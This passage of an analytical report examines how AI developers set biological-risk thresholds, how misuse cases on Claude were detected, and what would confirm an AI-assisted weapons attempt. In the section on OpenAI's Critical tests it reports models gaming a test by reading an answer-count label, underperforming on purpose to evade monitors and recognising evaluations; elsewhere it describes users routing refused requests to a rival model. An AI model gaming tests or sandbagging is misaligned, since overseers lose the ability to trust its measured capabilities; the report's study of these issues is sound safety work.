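Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), on a scale loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 requires stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. In May 2025, the threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. Anthropic compared what such people could do with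 the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023, assuming that they had funding and up to a year.

That month Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's planning trial, in which scores averaged 63% with Opus 4 and 25% without it, an uplift of 2.53 times. This was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for the test. With Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scores averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times.

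These averages have wide margins of error. The threshold, an uplift of 2.8 times, corresponds to a score of 70%. With a margin of 13 points, Opus 4's score could be anywhere from 50% to 76%, so it might have been above the threshold. Sonnet 4 was clearly below it on these figures, since its margin of 11 points allows a score of at most 53%. Uncertainty about the control group would widen both ranges.

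Specialists from Deloitte also spent three days testing how much the models could help with known biological weapons. They judged that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it still made critical errors that would stop many attackers. Sonnet 4 had improved on earlier models, but not by enough to significantly increase the potential for harm.

Anthropic's rule allowed a model to stay at ASL-2 only if the company could rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic was comfortable ruling this out for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. A rule that required proof of danger would have left Opus 4 at ASL-2. Righetti's laboratory trigger does not specify what to do when a crossing can be neither confirmed nor excluded. Anthropic's rule was to act in that case, which makes sense if lacking necessary safeguards would do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones.

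The decision also made ASL-3 the default for every later model whose general abilities match or exceed those of Opus 4, as measured by automated tests. Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, because it now reserves such trials for weaker models that might not need ASL-3. This saves the cost of testing models that already get the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but it leaves the 2.53 figure as the latest result of its kind for a leading Claude model, nine months and several releases later. Some of the cheaper tests are no longer informative. The Claude models all beat the human experts' average of 22% on the VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, so Anthropic reports those scores only to show the trend.

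Under ASL-3, separate AI systems called classifiers check conversations as they happen and block dangerous biological and chemical content. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 to anyone who finds a new general way past them. It also protects its model weights against most thieves, though not against states or sophisticated insiders. Vetted users can get exemptions from the classifiers, and one life sciences company may have up to 10,000. With these measures in place, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible".

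Precautionary safeguards can hinder legitimate scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% because too many were false alarms. The company continued to block sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology.

### From fixed tests to a required argument

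Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, publishing version 3.0 in February and version 3.2 in April. Earlier versions specified tests that would indicate a model had passed a threshold, but according to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.2 does not. A developer should instead make "a compelling argument that there is no significant increase in likelihood" of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic then decides in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, whether a model has crossed a threshold.

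Anthropic still has to show safety, but the standard for confirming it has changed. An outsider could in principle have compared a test score with a figure chosen beforehand, but now has to judge whether an argument that Anthropic has already accepted is compelling.

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that good test scores do not translate easily into an estimate of how much a model would help a real attacker over months of work. Nobody knows the skills of the likely attackers, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and the tests use safe stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The risk also depends on safeguards, which capability tests do not measure. Under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic therefore plans to publish a risk report every three to six months that considers its models, including those it uses only internally, together with its safeguards.

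Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem" because the overall risk depends on what several developers do. Its risk reports therefore assess both how much risk its models add to that from other companies' models and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

Anterola and colleagues argue that if outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company can justify a fast release while claiming to meet much the same commitments as its rivals, which puts pressure on stricter rivals to follow. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had already criticised a clause in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. It allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add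 little risk. If several companies reason this way, they could all weaken their standards.

An argument can include evidence that no single score captures, so the new standard could well make judgments more accurate. The standard's weakness is that the company that wants to release the model also judges the argument.

### A threshold that models already met on paper

The revised policy has one threshold for each of Anthropic's two threat models, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In April 2026, a model met the CB-1 threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and the CB-2 threshold if it could significantly help stronger groups, such as moderately resourced teams with experts.

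In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published that month, Anthropic wrote that even CB-1 was defined too loosely for anyone to be confident whether a model passes it. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic also acknowledged that if the wording of CB-2 is taken "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" provide significant help to people working on novel weapons.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.7 did not pass CB-2, because such a literal reading did not match the risks that the policy was meant to address. This is reasonable, since a model that saves an expert team weeks of routine analysis arguably gives it significant help, even if the team would have succeeded anyway. But a threshold does little to constrain a company that can set it aside once its models fit the wording.

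Anthropic said it would probably revise the language, and its August 2026 risk report includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. The following month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described CB-2 as the ability to functionally replace rare expert talent, which the company considers the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. This is an improvement because it concerns the obstacle that holds attackers back. It also sets a higher bar than a literal reading of the April wording, and Anthropic adopted it after conceding that existing models met that reading.

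Stelling and colleagues warned in 2025 that outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate correction from a weaker commitment unless the company publishes a log of its changes with reasons. In this case, Anthropic had at least disclosed the problem with the wording months before changing it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Under the revised version, a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools of 2021 did. It has Critical capability if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention.

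In June 2025, OpenAI executives expected coming models to reach the High level soon, according to Fortune (2025). The next month, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and decided to "treat this launch as High". It lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI made the same decision for the reasoning version of GPT-5 later that summer. It also treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026 and all three GPT-5.6 models as High in the middle of that year.

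A model that OpenAI "treats as High" has the High safeguards, but OpenAI has not necessarily concluded that it can do what the High level describes. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Opus 4. By late 2026 both companies were making stronger statements. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent writer's review of the system card, quotes OpenAI's determination in November that its GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold. OpenAI's change of wording may not reflect a jump in ability, since Mowshowitz notes that scores on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly.

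OpenAI has also had to decide how it would recognise the Critical level. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports four tests in which the model had to predict the results of biology experiments. Three of the tests were new and used unpublished data. Where OpenAI tested more than one version of the model, the table gives the best score.

| What the model had to predict | Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Provisional Critical threshold |
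|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy vector assemble | Rank correlation | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | Share of variation explained | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The outcome of an experiment on virus–host interaction | Composite score | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves | Prediction error (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed all four thresholds, and on the gene-therapy task it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are evidence against Critical capability, but the thresholds are little more than educated guesses. OpenAI set them through internal discussion and expert advice, including a survey of 14 outside experts for the three new tests, and expects to change them. The tasks are also harmless proxies that measure how well a model predicts experimental results, and neither part of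 the Critical definition is about prediction alone.

A test can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to biology. OpenAI retired an earlier Critical-level test partly because some versions of the model worked out how many correct answers each question had from a label left in the test software. A low score is also reassuring only if the model was trying to do well, and when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected. Mowshowitz raises this worry about GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. He doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra deserves a Critical rating in biology but is not confident of this.

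Outside testing offers some reassurance. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It also found that an early variant rarely refused one set of dangerous requests when the separate classifiers were off. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all, and the versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout.

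OpenAI might still release a model that reached its Critical threshold in biology, as it has done in cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", and within weeks it concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It strengthened its protections, including those on internal use, and then released the model. OpenAI's original framework allowed it to deploy only models rated medium or below after accounting for safeguards. The April 2025 framework leaves room to release a model with Critical capability.

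### Google DeepMind's single level and the ratings of late 2026

Google DeepMind has changed its biological threshold more than once. The early version of its Frontier Safety Framework had a level for models that could enable amateurs to develop known biological threats. By May 2025 the threshold applied to models that could help a "low-resourced actor" significantly, substantially increasing the actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Since September 2025 the threshold, called CBRN uplift level 1, has applied to models that give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". According to Anterola and colleagues, this is the company's only CBRN threshold, so it has no equivalent of CB-2 or Critical.

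| Company | Lower biological level | Upper biological level | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: helps people with basic training make known weapons | CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026): reaches CB-1, falls short of CB-2 |
| OpenAI | High: helps novices create known threats | Critical: enables experts to create novel threats, or does the whole process itself | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 2026): High |
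| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1: adds expected harm at severe scale | None | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025): below level 1 |

None of these models has an upper-level biological rating. Anthropic holds its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It released Mythos 5.2 in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical organisations must apply for access, while the general public gets the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards. The Google DeepMind rating is more than a year old and should not be taken to cover the company's later models.

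The 2025 ratings are difficult to compare. Within about six months, Anthropic and OpenAI applied their stronger biological safeguards to leading models, and Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's lower capability level. Gemini may have been less capable in biology, but the companies also used different thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they could not rule out that their models had reached theirs. A government that treated the three ratings as measurements on the same scale could easily misjudge which model was the most dangerous.

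### Agreement on wording and the lack of numbers

The Frontier Model Forum compared the frameworks of six member companies as they stood in May 2025 and found that they generally included some version of the same biological threshold. The threshold is whether a model, compared with other available resources, significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The forum calls this "non-expert uplift". It recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards, since information alone may not get an attacker past the practical obstacles.

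The companies agree least on the most important point, which is how much uplift counts. They require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the forum acknowledges that developers still have to judge for themselves how much that is. Two companies applying the shared threshold could therefore reach different conclusions from the same trial. If novices' success rose from 5% to 10%, one company could decide that the threshold had been met because the rate doubled, while the other could decide that it had not because the rate rose by only five percentage points.

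The companies also differ on what they compare a model with. OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's policy at the time used the online resources of 2023. Amazon and Meta used currently available research and tools. If the comparison includes the latest rival chatbots, each new model may seem to add almost nothing, even as the total help available to an attacker grows every year. A fixed baseline year prevents this but becomes less realistic over time, and the forum regards the choice as an open question.

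The companies also have no agreed standard of proof. The forum advises them to weigh several kinds of evidence together because a single test is unlikely to be decisive, but it says the field does not yet know which combination is enough.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, measured how specific the frameworks are. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the highest score given on each criterion would have scored 54% overall.

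All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they will accept. None expressed it as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". A hypothetical measurable tolerance might be that a company's models should add no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills over 1,000 people.

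The scores warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and many of the marks required subjective judgment. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 revisions. And as long as nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a biological attack, a company that published a precise risk tolerance would have no sound way to show that it was staying within it.

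That excuse does not apply to safeguards, which companies can test as often as they like. Stelling and colleagues looked for measurable standards, such as a promise that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards would succeed. No company scored above 10% on this criterion. An if-then commitment should specify the required safeguards as clearly as the capability that triggers them, and companies could set numerical standards for safeguards without first settling how dangerous their models are.

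## Anthropic's five biology cases of 2026 and what would count as a confirmed attempt

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases from the company's own platform in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. To the company's knowledge, no private company had disclosed such evidence before. Anthropic pointed out that capability tests can show what a model can do, but not whether anyone would use it to build a weapon. The report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

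The report covers seven areas, including biology, cyberattacks, surveillance and conventional weapons. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they don't show how common such use is. The biology cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos classes. The users had evaded the controls that keep Claude out of certain countries, and Anthropic banned the accounts it found.

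### The five cases

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked every exchange in a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties, on a mosquito-borne virus. They appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military research institute. This combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate, even though the exchanges had been blocked. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, covert access to Claude. The platform's developer had arranged for another company's model to handle requests that Claude refused.

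Anthropic banned the accounts that month, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' location, and informed governments and the other AI labs affected. The operator returned within days. When Anthropic looked again, the research had advanced and Claude was helping to edit the write-ups. The company inferred that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Claude helped with planning, data analysis and writing. Because classifiers block this kind of work on stronger models, all of it took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic judged the uplift limited and the help mainly clerical. It thought the research plan was at a very early stage, although labels on the data suggested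 the researcher's group had physical samples of the virus.

In the third case, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The application proposed poxvirus research at a state-associated laboratory. The classifiers did not block it because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, but Anthropic considered the findings equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or enhance the virus's defences against the immune system.

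The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and an AI system for optimising them, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other drugs. Another redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports. The classifiers hardly interfered with either project. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and this was expert research on new compounds with possible medical uses.

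### What Anthropic could not determine

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them at risk. Anthropic said it banned the users in the two toxin cases because they were in unsupported regions, which it could establish without deciding what the research was for.

The scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive science. An honest scientist could work with Claude on a project that someone else intends to turn into a weapon, and nothing in the conversation would reveal it.

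Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that the cases are evidence of significant dual-use research, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, by state-linked scientists who routinely evade its access controls. It did not consider them evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude."

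### Plots, ambiguous research or a test of safeguards

Many readers drew stronger conclusions than the report did. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not established. Volz wrote more carefully of "potential plots" in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. He quoted Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who had seen the report before its release, as calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was less certain in the same article: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

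Specialists interviewed for *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) thought the evidence was compatible with ordinary science. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, said that all the pathogens discussed are current public health threats somewhere, and that the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. He thought the users' secrecy might indicate a weapons programme, but they might equally be scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers and could not get them openly. Koblentz would judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme by looking at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Outsiders cannot check any of this while Anthropic withholds the names.

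Koblentz has the stronger argument. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a covert weapons programme is using Claude. If one is using it, Anthropic might have a 90% chance of finding cases like these. But it might have an 80% chance even if no such programme is using Claude, because many scientists in blocked countries do dual-use research and want to use it. With these invented figures, the cases raise the analyst's estimate only from 10% to about 11%. Weber may know of other evidence about state programmes, but the five cases add little to it.

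Opinions also differed on whether the safeguards had worked. In the CNN report *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips relayed Anthropic's view that they were working but that stronger ones would be necessary. She also described all 35 research efforts as potentially concerning, although Anthropic had called most of them ordinary. Common Dreams reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the country was relying on companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases, but he made a similar complaint, reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), and called for outside review of the most powerful models.

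The cases suggest that the classifiers work on the narrow range of content they target. They stopped the first grant application and kept the bird flu researcher on weak models. But the first group could turn to another company's model and later got help from Claude with its write-ups, and the other three projects went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably tell a user's intent in technical dual-use work, so developers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. A report on detected cases also cannot show how many others went undetected.

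### Four conditions for a confirmed attempt

Readers could call the five cases either plots or ordinary research partly because nobody had agreed in advance what counts as an AI-assisted attempt. The gaps in the evidence suggest that a confirmation standard should require intent, physical steps, a causal contribution by AI, and verification by someone other than Anthropic.

Intent means somebody directing the work wanted to make or use a weapon capable of mass harm. For a terrorist, the evidence might be a list of targets or messages to accomplices. For a state laboratory, it would be the kind of context Koblentz listed. As Biopreparat shows, investigators may need to examine the intent of whoever commissioned the work, not just that of the person typing.

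Obtaining materials for a weapon, equipping a workspace or handling the agent should count as a physical step, but a plan or a grant application should not. The step need not succeed, because a standard that required a finished weapon could be met too late.

A causal contribution is the hardest condition to define. Use of a chatbot is too weak a test. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, mentions an incident in which members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack. Pearl comments that a reputable book would probably have helped them too. Requiring proof that the attack would have been impossible without AI is too strict, because an attacker could nearly always have found another source eventually. A sensible middle course is to require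 evidence that AI got someone through a stage of the work that the other tools available to them would not have, or got them through it much faster. This applies the definition of uplift to one person instead of to the average of a trial group.

The fourth condition is that someone outside the company has checked the underlying records. A company might play down how much its model helped, or exaggerate a threat to advertise its vigilance or its model's power. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an anonymous social media user who complained that Anthropic's statements "cannot be verified". The complaint is fair, since the public cannot check them. Weber and Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report before publication, but their review would not meet this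 condition unless they also examined the accounts and conversations behind the report.

Anyone who adopts the standard also has to decide how sure to be that it has been met. If investigators were 90% sure of each condition and the four were independent, they would be only about 66% sure that all four held. In practice, the conditions will often be related. But an agency that wants to be 90% sure that all four held should say so in advance, because each condition can seem likely even when the overall case is weak.

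None of the five biology cases meets the standard. Intent is unknown in all of them, and no outsider has publicly verified any. The bird flu case has the best evidence of physical work, but Anthropic judged Claude's help in it to be limited. Opus 5 contributed most visibly in the poxvirus case, where it wrote in an hour a proposal that might take a scientist weeks, but the laboratory still had to do the proposed work.

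### A missile group and two explosions

The same report describes a case with much better evidence of intent and physical steps. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of over 2,000 km, and several versions of a third missile. Anthropic did not name the group, but Volz and McPhillips both took it to be linked to the Iran-backed Houthis.

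The group used Claude in place of human software engineers to write and test the software that steers a missile. It ran several instances of Claude at once and gave each a role, such as writing code, doing research or reviewing the code. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude to work out why.

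In this case, intent and physical steps are hardly in doubt. The evidence that AI contributed is also fairly good, since Claude did work that would otherwise have required engineers. But the group already had the hardware and some expertise, and nobody knows how far it would have got by other means. A failed test shows that the group was trying to build a weapon and used AI to do so, but not that AI brought it closer to a working one. Anthropic shared its findings with partners, but no government has publicly confirmed them, so the case falls short on verification. It also concerns conventional weapons, so it would not set off a CBRN trigger even if fully verified.

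Two explosions in the United States in 2025 have the opposite strengths as evidence. On 1 January, an Army Special Forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The city's police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. In May, a man died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal investigators reported that he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives, and they charged another man with supplying him chemicals.

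In both cases, someone other than the AI company reported the chatbot use, and the physical steps are undisputed, but there is no evidence that the chatbots made a difference. The trained soldier could probably have found the same publicly available facts with a search engine, and the Palm Springs bomber allegedly had human help. Both attacks were also conventional explosions. A report that AI was used in an attack can therefore be true without changing any estimate of what AI enables.

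### Prosecutions with reported chatbot use

The closest case to a CBRN trigger is a plot in India to use ricin, a plant toxin. In November 2025, police in Gujarat arrested a doctor and two other men with alleged links to Islamic State's Khorasan branch (ISKP). According to WaterISAC's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), the doctor had bought materials and turned his home into a crude laboratory, but had not yet isolated the toxin. He followed detailed instructions from a foreign handler and used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them. India's National Investigation Agency charged the three men in May 2026 with conspiring to commit mass poisoning, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026).

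If the allegations are true, the plot meets the conditions for intent and physical steps but not the third condition, because a human handler supplied detailed instructions and the plotters also used an ordinary search engine. ChatGPT may have saved the doctor some time in finding suppliers, but nothing in the public account shows that he needed it.

The evidence for ChatGPT's involvement is also weaker than it looks. A company generated the WaterISAC document, a digest of Indian press reports, with its own software and did not edit it for content. The document advises users to verify critical details. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, calls the plot an early example of knowledge-seeking through AI, but takes the claim about the chatbot from the same digest and so does not independently confirm it. Early accounts also differed on other facts. A source close to the investigation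 told ThePrint (*Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*) that police were still testing the toxin's purity and did not know how the men planned to use it, while the digest lists several kinds of target.

Past ricin cases are another reason for caution. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, almost one a year, none of which caused mass casualties. One more attempt, by someone with a chatbot, is about what an analyst would expect if AI made no difference. A successful purification by someone without training would be far more surprising.

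Similar charges continue to appear elsewhere. Phillips (2026), in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, reports that a US grand jury indicted a man in October 2026 for possessing ricin. Because the charges concern possession, prosecutors do not need to prove how he learned about the toxin, and a court could convict a defendant in such a case without considering whether AI had helped.

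Other prosecutions with reported chatbot use are further from meeting the trigger. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) reports that Indian investigators allege that a man accused over the 2025 car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort, which killed 11 people, used ChatGPT to research how to build explosive rockets. He allegedly tested the rockets in forests, but they were conventional weapons, and the blast itself came from a car. NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025) describes a North Carolina case in which police accused a woman of using ChatGPT to research lethal drugs to kill her husband. The alleged method was chemical, but there was only one intended victim.

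| Case | Intent to use or build a weapon | Physical steps | Causal contribution by AI | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito-borne virus | Unknown | Inferred by Anthropic | Blocked at first, later editorial help | None public |
| Bird flu virus | Unknown | Group probably had samples | Limited, mainly clerical | None public |
| Poxvirus application | Unknown | None shown | Wrote the whole application | None public |
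| Two toxin projects | Unknown, largely medical aims stated | None shown, work done on computers | Research help of uncertain value | None public |
| Yemeni missiles (conventional) | Yes | Yes, failed test | Probably substantial | None public |
| Las Vegas and Palm Springs (conventional) | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Police and federal investigators |
| Indian toxin plot | Alleged | Yes, toxin reportedly not isolated | Not shown | Police inquiry, but AI's role known only from press reports |

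No chemical or biological prosecution among these cases meets the standard. There may be other cases that received little coverage, or in which investigators had no reason to mention a chatbot, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

### Which threat model an attempt would support

An attempt that met all four conditions would still matter more for some threat models than for others. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases had training, colleagues and often laboratories. If one of them turned out to be working for a weapons programme, Anthropic's second threat model, in which a well-resourced team develops a novel weapon, would look more plausible. It would be almost no evidence about whether a beginner could make a known weapon, because these scientists already had the practical skills that beginners lack.

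In a September 2026 survey described by Bettelheim and Owens, 70% of more than 100 national security experts believed that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would within two to three years. The experts saw the main danger in AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states. The five cases provide no new evidence about people without training. They also don't change the inputs to Righetti's estimate of expected deaths, since he considered only individuals and very small groups.

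The Indian doctor's case is harder to classify. His medical degree isn't laboratory training in making weapons, and he had a handler. His case would have supported the first threat model, in which AI raises individuals or small groups towards expert level, if he had purified the toxin with the chatbot's help and without the handler's. According to the digest, he had instructions, equipment, a search engine and a chatbot, but had not isolated the toxin when police arrested him. His failure is only weak evidence against this model, because police may have arrested him before he had time to finish.

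Neither of Anthropic's threat models describes well the groups that fall between novices and state laboratories. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, though not invent new ones or manufacture them without access to the biology supply chain. He bases this partly on a related task, designing proteins that bind to a target, where the share of designs that worked rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to half in 2025. A small team can make progress at the 2025 rate but hardly at the 2022 rate. If Kaelber is right, the most informative event would be a small group with ordinary biology training completing work that used to require a large laboratory. Investigators would then have to examine the group's biological design tools as well as its chatbots.

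The Yemeni case resembles this pattern in another field. A group with hardware but apparently too few software engineers used AI to fill the gap. It is reasonable to expect AI to help most where a group lacks only one thing and AI can provide it on a computer. The case therefore makes it somewhat more plausible that AI could help an established weapons team with computational tasks, including in biology, but it provides no evidence about wet-lab skill.

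### Establishing what the AI contributed

After a biological attack, investigators might first have to establish that it was an attack. Anthropic noted that the mosquito-borne virus in its first case circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. Investigators would then have to find the people responsible before they could ask whether AI had helped.

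The best records are usually on a company's servers, and police may not know they exist. Pearl summarises a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026 that hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons during the previous summer. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers deadly accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The company said it refers queries to law enforcement when it considers them a credible, real-world danger. Some of the users may have been curious teenagers or novelists, but no one outside the company can judge that without seeing the exchanges.

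Company records also have gaps. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI provider keeps no record of their conversations, and the platform in Anthropic's first case used such a service to hide its content. A reseller's account can mix many people's messages, as in the poxvirus case, where more than a dozen customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. People also use several models. When Claude refused the virologists' requests, the platform sent those requests to a competitor, and according to Gounder, Anthropic did not disclose which competitor or whether its model answered. Investigators would need both companies' records to reconstruct what the group had learned. If a suspect runs a model on their own computer, no company has a record of the conversations.

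A seized phone or laptop can fill some of these gaps. In the Indian case, the information about ChatGPT came from an analysis of the doctor's browser and chat history, according to the digest. Purchase records and laboratory notes can then show whether he acted on an answer, and when. If a suspect tried a step and failed, asked a chatbot, changed his method and succeeded, the chatbot probably helped. If he had bought the right equipment before he first asked, it probably didn't.

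Investigators can establish within days that someone used a chatbot. Las Vegas police announced the chatbot use six days after the explosion, and Indian newspapers reported on the doctor's searches within a week of his arrest. Working out whether the chatbot made a difference takes far longer and needs specialists who can judge both its answers and the laboratory work. Even in the Active Site trial, which had a control group and detailed records, the first explanation of why novices failed at the DNA task proved only partly correct. Police with one suspect, incomplete logs and no comparison group will rarely reach a more reliable conclusion.

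A government could therefore lose months by waiting for a full answer, but if it acts on the first report that a chatbot was involved, it will often be reacting to a coincidence. It could reduce this problem by setting two levels of confirmation in advance. Police-verified evidence of intent, physical steps and AI use could be enough for temporary, easily reversed measures, such as ordering companies to preserve their records and confidentially warning other developers. The government should revise its estimate of what AI enables only after independent scientists have examined the conversations alongside the physical evidence. The order to preserve records is the most urgent measure, because the scientists may have nothing to examine without the conversations.

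## The release of an unrestricted biology-capable model

A model's release is public, and its date and the developer responsible are clear, whereas investigators may need months to work out what a chatbot contributed to a plot. A release is also permanent, because the developer cannot recall files that others have copied or fix weak safeguards in those copies. The model's abilities are harder to establish, and outsiders often measure them only after the release, when a bad result comes too late to prevent it.

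A late discovery matters less with a closed model because users can reach it only through servers that the developer or its partners control. OpenAI fixed the gap in refusals that SecureBio had found before launching GPT-6.2 Astra, and could also have fixed it afterward. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test of AI agents on biological tasks, recommends particular care with open weights because nobody can revoke them or control who uses them.

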